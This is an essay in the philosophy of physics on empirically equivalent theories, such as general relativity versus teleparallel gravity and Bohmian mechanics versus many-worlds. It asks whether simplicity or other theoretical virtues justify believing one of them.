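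The action of general relativity adds up the curvature scalar R over a region of spacetime. For a connection that preserves lengths and has no curvature of its own, Beltrán Jiménez and colleagues show that

R = −T − 2∇_μT^μ

Here R is still Einstein's curvature, calculated from the metric, T is a sum of products of torsion components, and T^μ is a vector built from the torsion. The last term is a divergence, so adding it up over a region gives a flow through the region's boundary, which has the same role as F(end) − F(start). The teleparallel theory's action adds up −T, so it differs from Einstein's only by a boundary term and leads to the same equation for the metric. A similar formula, with a different divergence, relates R to a quantity built from non-metricity.

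Every solution of Einstein's equation therefore carries over, including the Schwarzschild solution and gravitational waves. What changes is the account of free fall. In the teleparallel theory, a falling apple no longer follows a straightest path but obeys

d²x^μ/dτ² + Γ^μ_νλ (dx^ν/dτ)(dx^λ/dτ) = K^μ_νλ (dx^ν/dτ)(dx^λ/dτ)

where Γ is now the flat connection and K is built from the torsion. The left side is the apple's departure from straight motion, and Wolf and colleagues read the right side as a gravitational force. The symmetric theory has an equation of the same form, with a term built from non-metricity in place of K.

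### Does the boundary term matter?

The curvature scalar R in Einstein's usual action contains second derivatives of the metric, so fixing the metric at the edge of a region isn't enough to let us ignore the boundary term. In *Respecting Boundaries*, Wolf and Read (2023) point out that this action therefore cannot describe an isolated system, such as a black hole seen from far away, if one fixes only the metric at the edge. The teleparallel action can, because it contains only first derivatives. If one identifies each theory with its action, general relativity and teleparallel gravity are not empirically equivalent.

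Wolf and Read think general relativity can still describe black holes. Physicists add the Gibbons-Hawking-York boundary term to its action, and the two theories then give a black hole the same mass and entropy. Wolf and Read conclude that theories can share equations of motion without being empirically equivalent, and that boundary conditions should count as part of a theory's content.

The matter is less settled in quantum theory. One way to quantize a theory is to add up contributions from all possible histories, each weighted by its action. *Euclidean actions and static black hole entropy in teleparallel theories* (2024) notes that a boundary term with no classical effect can change the result. In *Role of spacetime boundaries in Einstein's other gravity*, Oshita and Wu (2017) obtained the correct black-hole entropy from the teleparallel boundary term. However, Fiorini, González and Vásquez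 (2023) found in *Reference Frames and Black Hole Thermodynamics* that whether this term matches the Gibbons-Hawking-York term depends on an arbitrary choice of reference directions. According to *Conventionalism, cosmology and teleparallel gravity* (2023), nobody yet knows whether all the versions can give a consistent account of black-hole thermodynamics.

The same paper raises a question about the overall shape of spacetime, because the teleparallel theory in its usual form cannot describe every spacetime that general relativity allows. It leaves out those that have no smooth set of reference directions covering the whole spacetime, much as compass bearings do not cover the Poles. This may not be a real loss, since particles such as electrons seem to require the same sort of reference directions.

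Astronomers cannot measure any of this today, and nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. The classical theories agree on every test proposed so far for ordinary spacetimes. If their quantum versions turned out to differ, an experiment might one day favour one of them, which would show that the underdetermination was transient.

### Knox's case for a single spacetime

The philosopher Eleanor Knox argued in 2011 that the teleparallel theory describes the same curved spacetime as general relativity, so the two are not rivals. Rods and clocks measure the same metric in both theories, and the metric fixes Einstein's connection. Knox therefore suspects that general relativity's entities are still present in the teleparallel theory under other names.

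Knox also objects to the theory's surplus structure. Physicists usually formulate it with a tetrad, a set of four reference arrows at each point of spacetime, one for time and three for space. Specifying a tetrad takes sixteen numbers at each point, while the metric takes ten. The other six describe the arrows' orientation and velocity, which neither observation nor the theory's equations determine. Two tetrads could agree everywhere until noon and differ afterwards without breaking any law. If the tetrad is real, the theory is indeterministic in a way that general relativity is not.

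Knox relies most on an argument about force-free motion. Knox holds that spacetime is whatever defines the local inertial frames, in which force-free bodies move uniformly and the laws of physics take their simplest form. These frames must be the same for every kind of interaction. In a small, freely falling laboratory, the coefficients of Einstein's connection vanish and the laws look like those of special relativity. The coefficients of a connection with torsion can never all vanish in ordinary coordinates. So on Knox's view, Einstein's connection plays the role of spacetime in both theories.

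### Mulder and Read's reply

Mulder and Read find none of these arguments decisive. One can build Einstein's connection from teleparallel quantities, but one can also build the teleparallel connection from Einstein's by adding K, so this doesn't show which is basic and which is derived. They also question the argument about inertial frames, because a connection with torsion still defines straight lines, and someone who doesn't already accept Knox's definition of spacetime can use those lines as the standard of force-free motion.

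Mulder and Read reply that the surplus structure leads to indeterminism only if one treats the six extra numbers as physical, which nobody has to do. The potentials in electromagnetism have a similar freedom, and removing it leaves the electric and magnetic fields. But Mulder and Read think that removing the freedom from the teleparallel theory does not lead directly to general relativity, because one must still translate torsion into curvature.

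In *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?*, Weatherall and Meskhidze (2024) give a reason to doubt this last reply. Each spacetime of general relativity corresponds to many teleparallel ones, with the same metric but different torsion. If those count as different possibilities, the teleparallel theory posits facts that no observation could reveal. If they count as the same possibility, they share only the metric, and a theory of the metric alone is general relativity. The compass rule has the same problem. Navigators could measure bearings from north, or from a reference direction that varies from place to place, and still agree about every distance. Each convention gives a different torsion, and nothing about the globe makes one of them correct.

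Mulder and Read describe how one might detect torsion. Two messengers set out at right angles, walk the same distance, turn to face each other's original direction and walk that distance again. If they fail to meet, space may have torsion. But the result depends on what the messengers count as walking straight and turning through a right angle. Ships that steer by compass find a gap, while ships that follow great circles may find a different gap or, on a small enough scale, none. Mulder and Read accept that, if both theories are viable, no instrument measures curvature or torsion as such, and they conclude that a realist cannot confidently say that spacetime is curved.

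Weatherall and Meskhidze's dilemma seems stronger than this reply. Someone can still believe in torsion, but must accept either that its actual value is unknowable or that it has no definite value beyond what the metric fixes. Knox's definition of spacetime is open to question, as Mulder and Read say, but the dilemma doesn't depend on it.

### General relativity as the common core

When two theories agree on every prediction, one can sometimes keep what they share and discard the rest. Neo-Newtonian spacetime, for example, discards absolute velocity. Wolf and colleagues apply this strategy to the three theories of gravity. The theories disagree about the connection, which describes how things fall, but all three have the metric, and the metric determines Einstein's connection without any further choice. Their common core is therefore general relativity.

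Wolf and colleagues caution that finding a common core does not show that the original theories are false, so one also needs an argument that something is wrong with them. They add that the structure general relativity lacks may turn out to be useful. Some physicists value the teleparallel theory because it resembles the theories of the other forces, in which a field responds to a conserved quantity such as electric charge. They think this explains why energy and momentum are the source of gravity. But general relativity has the advantage of explaining why all bodies fall alike.

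The three geometries also suggest different ways to modify gravity, as *The Non-Relativistic Geometric Trinity of Gravity* (2023) points out. To explain the accelerating expansion of the universe, physicists often replace R in the action with some function of R, or T with some function of T. The resulting theories are no longer equivalent. If R equals −T plus a divergence, for example, then R² contains the divergence multiplied by T. That product is not itself a divergence, so it affects the equations of motion, and observations can distinguish a theory based on R² from one based on T². This is a good reason for physicists to study all three geometries, but it isn't evidence that torsion exists. If one of the modified theories succeeds, the evidence will favour that theory over its modified rivals.

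### Newton's force or Newton-Cartan's curvature?

Newton's theory of gravity and Newton-Cartan theory predict the same trajectories, given extra conditions that rule out a rotation of the whole universe, but spacetime is flat in the first theory and curved in the second. Newton-Cartan theory treats the slope of the gravitational potential Φ as part of the connection instead of as a force, with Γ^i_00 = ∂Φ/∂x^i when t is the time coordinate. Poisson's equation becomes R_00 = 4πGρ.

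Each Newtonian description translates into one Newton-Cartan description, but not the other way round. Suppose that every body in the universe shifts by the same distance b(t), which may change with time in any way, so that a body at x is now at x + b(t). Each body gains the same acceleration, b̈. Newton's laws still hold if the potential changes from Φ to

Φ − b̈·x

where x now stands for the shifted position. The added term is a uniform slope, so it makes no difference to Poisson's equation. All distances between bodies stay the same. The solar system gives an approximate illustration, since it falls towards the centre of the Galaxy at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, and the planets' motions around the Sun hardly show it.

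The two Newtonian descriptions contain different forces and disagree about which bodies are unaccelerated, but they correspond to the same Newton-Cartan spacetime. The philosopher Clark Glymour concluded in the 1970s that Newton's theory and Newton-Cartan theory are different theories, and that the evidence better supports Newton-Cartan theory, which doesn't use an unobservable potential.

James Weatherall argues that this depends on how one interprets Newton's theory. If descriptions that differ by b(t) represent different possibilities, Glymour is right. Newton's theory is then also not deterministic, because b(t) could be zero until noon tomorrow and nonzero afterwards. This problem doesn't arise for an isolated system, because it has a natural standard of unaccelerated motion. If the descriptions represent the same possibility, one can translate either theory into the other and back without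 losing anything, so Weatherall counts them as equivalent. Classical spacetime would then have two equally good descriptions, one with curvature and one without.

Knox agrees that there is only one theory but holds that its spacetime is curved. Newton's laws can't distinguish a frame at rest from one that falls freely in a uniform field, so freely falling frames meet Knox's conditions for being inertial. Newton-Cartan theory is the version that treats them as inertial from the start.

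Weatherall's and Knox's positions are closer than they appear. If descriptions that differ by b(t) are equivalent, they share only a standard of rotation, not one of unaccelerated motion. Calling spacetime "flat" then means much less than Newton would have meant by it, and someone who accepts this version of Newton's theory has already given up his account of force-free motion.

The disagreement matters more for what the theories explain and where they lead. Newton-Cartan theory explains why gravitational and inertial mass are equal, and it is the limit of general relativity. Weatherall and Meskhidze report that the teleparallel theory's limit is ordinary Newtonian gravity, without torsion, so each relativistic theory has a non-relativistic counterpart that explains falling in a similar way. Wolf and colleagues add that physicists now use Newton-Cartan geometry to model the quantum Hall effect,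 in which the electrical resistance of a thin, cold layer of material changes in steps as a magnetic field gets stronger. Orbits are still easier to calculate with Newton's own version.

### Three accounts of quantum measurement

In quantum mechanics, Schrödinger's equation turns a superposition of an electron's states into a superposition of pointer readings, yet people only ever see one reading. The three best-known realist accounts of this differ as follows:

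| | Bohmian mechanics | Many-worlds | Collapse theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exists | Particles with definite positions, and a wave function | A wave function with many branches | A wave function, often with matter or events in space that depend on it |
| Results of a measurement | One | All, each in its own branch | One |
| Deterministic | Yes | Yes, for all branches together | No |
| Motion without forces | Particles whose paths can bend | Spreading waves | Spreading waves with rare random jumps |
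| Agrees with standard quantum mechanics | Yes, given an assumption about positions | Yes, if it can account for probability | No |

Louis de Broglie presented the main idea of Bohmian mechanics in 1927, and David Bohm developed it into a full theory in 1952. The wave function obeys Schrödinger's equation and never collapses. Each particle also has a definite position, and the wave function determines its velocity. If ψ = R e^(iS/ħ), a single particle on a line moves at

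dx/dt = (1/m) ∂S/∂x

With several particles, S depends on all their positions, so one particle's velocity can depend instantly on where a distant one is. This is how the theory violates Bell's inequality. The theory also implies that the electron in a hydrogen atom's lowest state stands still, because S is the same everywhere. An electron that has passed through a pair of slits follows a curved path even where no ordinary force acts on it.

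The standard statistics follow from one calculation and one assumption. Schrödinger's equation implies that

∂|ψ|²/∂t = −∂(|ψ|²v)/∂x

where v is the velocity given by Bohm's formula. The same equation describes how the density of a crowd changes if everyone at x walks with velocity v. So if particles have positions distributed according to |ψ|² at one time, the distribution will match |ψ|² at all later times. The assumption, known as quantum equilibrium, is that they do start with this distribution. A pointer reading or a printed number is an arrangement of particles, so the theory then gives every possible record the same probability as standard quantum mechanics does.

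Bohmian mechanics is equivalent to standard quantum mechanics only in quantum equilibrium, when particle positions are distributed according to |ψ|². Antony Valentini has argued that particles may have started with some other distribution, which would have allowed signals faster than light. Computer simulations show some such distributions approaching |ψ|², and Valentini has suggested looking for traces of the original distribution in radiation from the early universe. Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì argue instead that observers would find the usual statistics in the overwhelming majority of possible universes. Most supporters of Bohmian mechanics accept quantum equilibrium, and therefore that no one can predict a particle's path better than standard quantum mechanics allows.

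In 2025 a team at the University of Twente reported in *Nature* that an experiment with light challenged Bohmian mechanics. The team inferred a speed for photons in a region that classical particles could not enter, where Bohm's formula gives a speed of zero. Defenders of the theory replied that it predicts exactly the pattern of light the team recorded. The reply seems right, because the experiment measured how light spread between two neighbouring channels, and the team needed a further assumption to turn this into a speed.

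Many-worlds, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, keeps the wave function and Schrödinger's equation and adds nothing. After a measurement, decoherence separates the wave function into branches, and the pointer shows a different result in each. The theory doesn't need quantum equilibrium, but its defenders must explain what it means for a result to have a probability of 90 per cent if every result occurs. David Deutsch and David Wallace have argued that a rational person who expects to branch should weight the branches by |ψ|². Critics object that the argument assumes too much about rationality, or that it concerns how to bet rather than what to expect. If the critics are right, many-worlds doesn't predict the observed statistics, so its equivalence with standard quantum mechanics also depends on a disputed step.

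### Why collapse theories can be tested

Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published the first detailed collapse theory in 1986. They changed Schrödinger's equation so that each particle's wave function occasionally shrinks, at random, to a width of about 10⁻⁷ metres. At the rate they chose, 10⁻¹⁶ per second, this happens to a given particle about once in 300 million years. A one-gram pointer contains more than 10²³ particles, and in a superposition of two readings their positions are all linked. The collapse of any one particle therefore leaves the pointer at a single reading, so the superposition lasts less than a millionth of a second.

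A later version, continuous spontaneous localization, replaces the jumps with a constant random disturbance. Both versions predict that large enough objects will not interfere, while Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds predict no such limit. The interference experiment with sodium particles of 172,000 daltons is far from testing the original rate. In continuous localization, the effect on a particle smaller than 10⁻⁷ metres grows as the square of its mass. The sodium particles were in flight for about a hundredth of a second, so their fringes would have been noticeably weakened only by a collapse rate above roughly 10⁻⁸ per second, which is a hundred million times the original rate.

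Searches for X-rays are much more sensitive. A random disturbance shakes charged particles and makes them emit radiation, so ordinary matter should emit very faint X-rays. In 2022 the Majorana Demonstrator, an underground germanium detector in South Dakota, found no such X-rays and improved the limits on the collapse rate by a factor of 40 to 100 over comparable searches. In 2025 XENONnT, a liquid-xenon dark matter experiment under a mountain in Italy, tightened the limits by another factor of about 100. This excluded the original values of the rate and the width for the first time.

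The result applies to the simplest version of the theory, in which the disturbance contains all frequencies equally. A disturbance without the highest frequencies would not produce X-rays, and experiments on the heating and jitter of very cold objects set weaker limits on it. Defenders can also choose a lower rate. But unlike the mass of Proca's photon, the rate cannot be lowered indefinitely, because below some rate a visible pointer would remain in a superposition and the theory would no longer explain why people see one result. The underdetermination is therefore transient, meaning that better experiments could end it.

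### Wallace's argument

That leaves Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds as the standard example of theories that no experiment can distinguish. In *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined by evidence* (2023), Wallace argues that this example fails too. The proof that Bohmian mechanics gives the right statistics applies to non-relativistic quantum mechanics, in which the number of particles is fixed. Much of the evidence for quantum mechanics involves light, which matter creates and absorbs. Describing this requires quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with special relativity.

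Wallace's example is the colour of the sky. Air molecules scatter light with a strength proportional to 1/λ⁴, where λ is the wavelength, so blue light at 450 nanometres scatters about four times as much as red light at 650. Lord Rayleigh found this rule with classical physics, but physicists need a quantum theory of molecules and light together to calculate from the molecules' structure how much light they scatter. Wallace holds that nobody has yet extended Bohmian mechanics, or any collapse theory, to interacting quantum fields in a way that reproduces such results. Many-worlds needs no extension, because it adds nothing to the equations physicists already use.

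Bohmians reply that they have made a good start. John Bell sketched a version for quantum fields in 1984, and in 2004 Dürr, Goldstein, Roderich Tumulka and Zanghì described a general method in which particles follow Bohmian paths until, at random moments, some appear or disappear, at rates chosen to keep the distribution equal to |ψ|². Other versions give definite values to fields instead of particles. They add that they don't have to derive each result again, because if the theory gives the right probabilities for the arrangement of matter in a laboratory, it also does so for everything that instruments record there, including the brightness of the sky.

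This reply has force, but it assumes that someone can specify the arrangement of matter within a realistic field theory and show that it tracks the pointers and printouts. The existing models usually make the mathematics manageable by ignoring very short distances. They also single out one standard of simultaneity, which no experiment can detect and which special relativity does without. Nobody has yet shown that Bohmian mechanics can be extended to all of particle physics, though Wallace has not shown that it cannot. Exact agreement between Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds is therefore established only for part of quantum physics. Even a successful extension may not be deterministic, since in the 2004 models particles appear and disappear at random.

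## Is simplicity a reason to believe one of two exactly equivalent theories?

General relativity and its teleparallel equivalent agree on every test that anyone has proposed for ordinary spacetimes, but they disagree about whether spacetime is curved. Someone who finds general relativity simpler may want to treat that as a reason to believe in curvature, but they can't find out whether it is one by doing more experiments.

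A Bayes factor favoured Einstein's theory over repaired versions of Newton's, but no Bayes factor can favour either of two exactly equivalent theories, because both give every possible observation the same probability. The Bayes factor between them is always 1, so evidence leaves the prior odds unchanged. Someone who starts out thinking one three times as probable as the other should still think so after a million experiments. As Norton points out in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003), the prior probabilities fix in advance how belief is divided between such theories.

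The kind of simplicity that Jefferys and Berger measured can't favour one of two exactly equivalent theories, because both spread their probability over the possible results in the same way. Akaike's criterion can't either, because it compares theories with different predictions, as Chen (2023) observes in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*. If simplicity favours one of the two theories, it must be another kind, such as shorter laws or fewer kinds of entity, and it must already count in the prior odds.

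### Simplicity as a convenience

Van Fraassen thinks simplicity should not affect the odds we give to equivalent theories. Simplicity and explanatory power are reasons to use a theory or work on it, he argues, but they "cannot rationally guide our epistemic attitudes and decisions" (quoted by Tulodziecki). The best argument for this view is that nobody has explained why the world should be simple. In *When is the simpler theory better?*, Sober grants that simpler theories are easier to remember, manipulate and test, but says the hard problem is why this should bear on what the world is like. He thinks two methods can solve it, one based on how probable the theories make the data and the other on choosing models that predict well. Both methods need theories that make different predictions, so neither applies to theories that are exactly equivalent.

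Probability also supports van Fraassen's caution. A true theory is empirically adequate, but a theory can be empirically adequate without being true. So the claim that general relativity is empirically adequate is at least as probable as the claim that it is true.

Constructive empiricism has difficulty with theories that disagree about observable things even though no evidence will ever separate them. Norton discusses a rival to geology in which the world began in 4004 BC, complete with its fossils. Every bone we dig up will fit both accounts. But dinosaurs are observable in van Fraassen's sense, since anyone who had been there would have seen them, so a constructive empiricist who accepts geology believes that dinosaurs once lived. The fossils can't be the whole reason for that belief, because they fit the rival too. If the rest of the reason is that geology is simpler or less contrived,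 then such virtues guide belief after all. Van Fraassen can reply that it may be rational to hold a belief that the evidence does not compel, but a realist can say the same about believing in curved spacetime.

*The Strong Occam's Razor*, a LessWrong post by the user cousin_it, applies a similar argument to action. It describes a sealed box in which someone will be tortured for fifty years, flung away so fast that no signal from it can ever return. A rival theory adds an exception to ordinary physics, by which the victim vanishes as soon as the box closes. Nobody outside could ever find evidence against the rival, yet hardly anyone would feel free to seal the box. cousin_it admits that the argument moves from what people ought to do to what is true, and may prove nothing. It does make it hard to regard the preference for ordinary physics as a mere convenience. But the example, like the dinosaurs,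 concerns something observable, since the victim could observe what happens inside the box. It therefore doesn't show that simplicity is a guide to things that nobody could observe.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon criticize van Fraassen's view that whether something explains an event depends on the questioner's interests. Without further limits, they argue, anything could explain anything. The positions of the planets at someone's birth, for example, could explain the date of their death. With limits, some theories explain better than others regardless of anyone's interests, so there is an objective virtue besides fitting the phenomena. Van Fraassen would not welcome this result, but an objective virtue need not be a sign that a theory is true.

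### Simplicity as a guide to the laws

Chen argues that anyone who thinks we can know the laws of nature must treat simplicity as evidence about them. In one of Chen's examples, standard electromagnetism posits charged particles and an electromagnetic field. A rival theory posits only the particles, but its laws include an extremely long formula for the value the field would have had at every place and time. The particles move the same way in both theories, so instruments made of particles give the same readings. The rival has fewer kinds of entity, but Chen thinks we are justified in believing in the field because the rival's laws are far more complicated.

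Chen's main argument concerns induction, the inference from what we have observed to what we have not. Suppose that force equals mass times acceleration until midnight tonight, and that afterwards

F = (8m⁹ − m⁵/7 + πm³ + km² + m)a

All the evidence so far fits the law that changes at midnight as well as it fits F = ma. Chen rejects the common argument that we should expect F = ma to continue because nature is uniform, since the world is plainly not uniform. The core of the Sun, for example, is nothing like the surface of the Earth. And the strange law is uniform in the sense that it applies at all times, because the change at midnight is part of its content. We rely instead on the laws being reasonably simple. A simple law can still produce an intricate world, just as repeating the rule "square the number and add c" produces the Mandelbrot set, whose patterns never exactly repeat, however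 far one zooms in.

According to Chen, science needs induction, and David Hume showed that no argument can justify it without being circular. We therefore have to start from an assumption, and Chen thinks the best candidate is that the laws of nature are simple.

An old objection is that simpler theories are often less probable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that simpler equations should have higher prior probabilities, and that Karl Popper later criticised the proposal on this ground. Every circle is an ellipse, for example, so the claim that a planet moves in a circle cannot be more probable than the claim that it moves in an ellipse. Chen answers that simplicity is a guide to which claims are laws, not to which are true. All laws are true, but a claim can be true without being a law. For example, the claim that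 either Einstein's equation holds or the universe has one of five odd shapes that violate it must be at least as probable as the claim that Einstein's equation holds. But the probability that the longer claim is a *law* can be tiny, so one can consistently regard Einstein's equation as the likelier law.

Some philosophers, following David Lewis, define the laws of nature as whichever summary of everything that ever happens best balances simplicity and informativeness. This definition makes simplicity part of what a law is, but Chen argues that Lewis's followers must still assume that the unobserved part of the world allows a simple summary, because nobody observes everything that happens.

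Chen makes a good case that induction needs something like simplicity, but the two laws of motion in the argument make different predictions about tomorrow. Chen counts laws as equivalent if both are compatible with all the evidence people will actually gather, which is weaker than agreeing on every possible observation. One could therefore expect future observations to fit a simple law and still have no opinion about whether spacetime is curved. Chen goes further, arguing that we are justified in preferring the electromagnetic field to the long formula and that only simplicity could justify this. Van Fraassen would deny that we are justified in believing in the field.

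Chen also accepts that simplicity has no single precise measure, and compares it to moral value. Helping a neighbour is clearly better than poisoning the neighbour's cat, even though other moral comparisons are hard. Similarly, Chen's contrived rivals are clearly less simple than the theories they compete with, but neither general relativity nor the teleparallel theory is clearly simpler than the other.

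A comment by Hal Finney on the LessWrong post describes Wei Dai's attempt to derive a precise preference for simplicity. Suppose that infinitely many computers together run every possible program, and that we exist in the output of every program that produces our experiences. A program n bits long runs on 1/2ⁿ of the computers, so most copies of us are in the output of short programs. If adding the god Odin to physics takes 100 extra bits, only about one copy in 10³⁰ lives in a world with Odin. But as another commenter replied, this theory probably has an equivalent rival without the infinitely many computers. Anyone who prefers Finney's version still needs a reason to believe one of two equivalent theories over the other.

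### Support from other theories

Laudan and Leplin think the problem rests on too narrow a view of evidence, which assumes that theories with the same observable consequences are equally supported. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan (1990) accepts that infinitely many theories entail any finite body of evidence, but denies that this makes them equally reasonable to believe.

Laudan and Leplin argued in 1991 that a theory can entail a result without gaining support from it. The hypothesis that regular Bible reading causes puberty in boys entails that a boy who reads the Bible regularly will reach puberty. Such boys do reach puberty, but nobody thinks this supports the hypothesis. Laudan and Leplin also argued that a theory can gain support from results it doesn't entail. Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in water, supported statistical mechanics, and so indirectly supported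 the atomic theory that belonged to the same programme. One of two equivalent theories might therefore have more support because it belongs to a larger theory that has succeeded elsewhere.

Hendrik Lorentz's and Einstein's theories show how this could work. Lorentz held that light travels through an ether, and that bodies shrink and clocks slow down when they move through it. A metre rod moving lengthwise at 30 kilometres per second, the Earth's orbital speed, shrinks by about five nanometres, but so does any ruler beside it, and no experiment can detect which bodies are at rest in the ether. Einstein's special relativity makes the same predictions without an ether. Special relativity then became part of general relativity, which has no state of absolute rest, so the evidence for general relativity also indirectly supports Einstein's version. A commenter on LessWrong says that Lorentz's absolute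 space and time would have made general relativity nearly impossible to discover.

Tulodziecki reports Samir Okasha's objection that Laudan and Leplin's response relies on incompatible principles about evidence. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 how such principles can conflict. One principle is that evidence supports any theory that entails it, and another is that evidence for a theory also supports everything the theory entails. The fact that grass is green follows from "grass is green and the Moon is made of cheese", so by the first principle it supports that conjunction. By the second, it also supports the claim that the Moon is made of cheese. Laudan and Leplin therefore need a rule for when support passes from one part of a theory to another. Probability theory supplies the rule that evidence supports a claim only if it makes the claim more probable, and the colour of grass does not make it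 more probable that the Moon is made of cheese.

A more serious objection is that the larger theory may have an equivalent rival too. A follower of Lorentz could try to build a version of general relativity with a hidden state of rest and the same predictions. If that succeeded, the two complete systems would again give every observation the same probability, and the Bayes factor would be 1. Indirect support may therefore help decide between parts of science, but not between complete systems that make all the same predictions. *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination* makes a related complaint, that Leplin inconsistently admits only those auxiliary hypotheses that fit theories scientists have already confirmed.

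Laudan and Leplin also argued that future instruments may distinguish theories that look equivalent today. Van Fraassen disputes that we observe things through instruments, and holds that even light is not observable, but this matters little here because anyone can see the reading on a detector. If the two theories predict different readings on some future detector, they were never exactly equivalent. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that two theories are exactly equivalent, but it gives no reason to believe one of them if they are.

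### One theory in two wordings

Norton suspects that most apparent rivals of this kind are really the same theory. Proving that two theories have the same observable consequences requires a manageable description of those consequences. For any well-made theory, that description will almost certainly use the theory's central concepts, since otherwise the theory wouldn't need them. The proof must therefore connect the two theories' central concepts, which is feasible only if the theories have similar structures. If each translates into the other without loss, they probably make the same claims. If one contains something extra, its rival makes the same predictions without it, so the extra part probably represents nothing physical. The proof that general relativity and the teleparallel theory are equivalent fits this description well, because it depends on one short formula relating curvature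 to torsion.

Norton doesn't hold that equivalent theories must be identical. Lorentz kept believing in the ether long after 1905, and he could do so without contradicting himself. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, ask when it is reasonable to treat two theories as one. A theory in French and its German translation are obviously the same theory. Scientific cases are rarely so simple, as Einstein's 1905 example of a magnet and a wire shows. In the physics of the time, moving the magnet towards the wire creates an electric field that drives a current. Moving the wire towards the magnet creates no electric field, but a force on the charges in the wire drives the same current. Einstein treated these as two descriptions of one situation, but to do so he had to deny that there is any fact about which object is really moving.

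Quine proposed that two formulations express the same theory if they are empirically equivalent and one can turn either into the other by reinterpreting its terms. For instance, swapping the words "electron" and "proton" throughout a textbook does not change its physics. Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, objects that this test also counts a theory of curved spacetime as the same theory as one of flat spacetime in which universal forces bend every path. Some philosophers have argued that the evidence supports one of these better than the other, and the test would make their dispute meaningless.

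Deferring to scientists about whether two theories are the same doesn't work either. In 1926 physicists accepted a proof that Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics were the same theory. Magnus, drawing on work by the philosopher of physics F. A. Muller, explains that they were not yet even empirically equivalent. At the time, Schrödinger regarded an electron as a spread-out cloud of charge, so a small detector should have caught only part of its charge. Matrix mechanics made no such prediction. Frost-Arnold and Magnus point out that treating the two as one theory was still fruitful, because John von Neumann soon found a more general theory that covered later versions of both.

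Frost-Arnold and Magnus offer two considerations instead of a test. Scientists should treat the theories as distinct if there is reason to think that future instruments will detect the difference. Before anyone had detected a neutrino, physicists could reasonably expect better detectors to find one, but no improvement to existing instruments would help them detect absolute velocity. Scientists should also treat the theories as distinct if the extra part of one theory helps them develop that theory further. Newton couldn't see how to do mechanics without absolute velocity, so he had good reason to keep it, but by 1905 Einstein had good reason to drop it.

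These guidelines are sensible, but they don't avoid the question about simplicity. Except in cases like the French and German versions, treating two theories as one means deciding that something in at least one of them doesn't exist, and Frost-Arnold and Magnus accept that this requires a good reason for believing in fewer things. Structural realists can avoid that decision because they believe what a theory implies about the relations between things, but not about their inner nature. Worrall defends this view in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* and concludes that empirically equivalent theories do not differ in any way that matters to knowledge, but accepting this means giving up on finding out whether spacetime is curved.

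### A theory with an undetectable extra

Frost-Arnold and Magnus also imagine a theory that consists of ordinary particle physics plus an undetectable dragon in a garage. The reason to prefer the simpler theory is clearest in cases like this. A conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts, so someone who is 90 per cent sure of particle physics can be at most 90 per cent sure of particle physics and the dragon. This is true whether or not nature is simple. A LessWrong user called shokwave suggested that our preference for simpler theories is just this penalty for extra premises.

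That explanation justifies only the razor of silence, which is to leave the dragon out of one's beliefs. The razor of denial, which is to believe that there is no dragon, requires a reason to think the dragon is improbable. "Particle physics and no dragon" is also a conjunction, and the probability calculus alone doesn't make it more probable than "particle physics and a dragon".

*The Devil Made Me Write This Post*, an essay on the same site, offers such a reason. If someone claims that Satan buried the dinosaur bones to deceive us, one can ask why it was Satan and not Loki, or aliens, since the evidence favours none of them over the others. If a thousand incompatible stories are equally well supported, none can have a probability above one in a thousand. The essay concludes that such theories are flawed because they are more specific than the evidence warrants, and that nobody needs to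 measure their simplicity. This is a good argument against any particular story, but it doesn't show that the general claim that *someone* buried the bones is improbable, because the probability of that claim is the sum of the probabilities of all thousand stories.

A deceiver who makes everything look as if a theory T were true is harder to dismiss than the dragon, because T is then false and the deceiver is no mere addition to it. The odds of T against this rival are

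[P(no deceiver) × P(T, if no deceiver)] / [P(deceiver) × P(the deceiver imitates T, if there is one)]

If a deceiver could have faked countless other worlds, including many that follow no laws, the probability that it would imitate T is very small and the odds favour T. But if a deceiver is as likely to imitate each theory as that theory is to be true when there is no deceiver, these two probabilities cancel. The odds then depend only on how probable it is that there is a deceiver, and no observation can change that probability.

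Norton thinks that these rivals fail for another reason. Working out what observers will see if the deceiver theory is true requires all of T, including the part that the deceiver theory contradicts. Norton calls this "gratuitous impoverishment", and holds that fossils are strong evidence for an ancient Earth and none for a creation in 4004 BC. On a Bayesian account that can't be quite right, because both theories give the fossils the same probability. But all the rival's successful predictions come from geology, and the only reason to choose the date 4004 BC is the wish for a rival. These are reasons to give the rival a low prior probability, and few people would give it a higher one.

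### When each theory has some virtues

Simplicity counts clearly against the dragon because ordinary particle physics is simpler and at least as good in every other respect, so nobody has to weigh simplicity against other virtues. Tulodziecki argues that among serious scientific rivals, one theory is almost never at least as good as the other in every respect. Scientists take a theory seriously partly because it has virtues such as scope, explanatory power or coherence with other theories, so each serious rival will have some. Even if these virtues were signs of truth, they would break a tie only if someone could weigh them against each other.

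The dispute over continental drift shows how hard that is. For much of the twentieth century, geologists disagreed about whether the continents had moved. Fixed continents fitted better with several established geological theories, but drift fitted better with the magnetism of ancient rocks and explained why similar fossils occur on different continents. For a long time, though, drift had no plausible mechanism. It also raised many questions that its supporters couldn't yet answer, while their opponents made progress on narrower puzzles. Both views were coherent and fruitful in some way, and geologists disagreed about how much each kind of coherence mattered. New evidence eventually settled the dispute, but no evidence could settle a dispute between exactly equivalent theories.

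Tulodziecki concludes that an anti-realist can rely on the lack of a principled way to compare two theories' virtues, without proving that the theories are equally virtuous. The choice between them is then at what Tulodziecki calls an epistemic impasse. Tulodziecki also thinks that an anti-realist can always produce a rival with some virtues, since even "everything is caused by fairies" is simple and unifies everything. That example is less convincing, because the bare claim about fairies predicts nothing in particular and so isn't equivalent to any scientific theory. To match general relativity, its supporters would have to add that the fairies always make things happen as Einstein's equation requires, which would just be general relativity with an extra claim about fairies.

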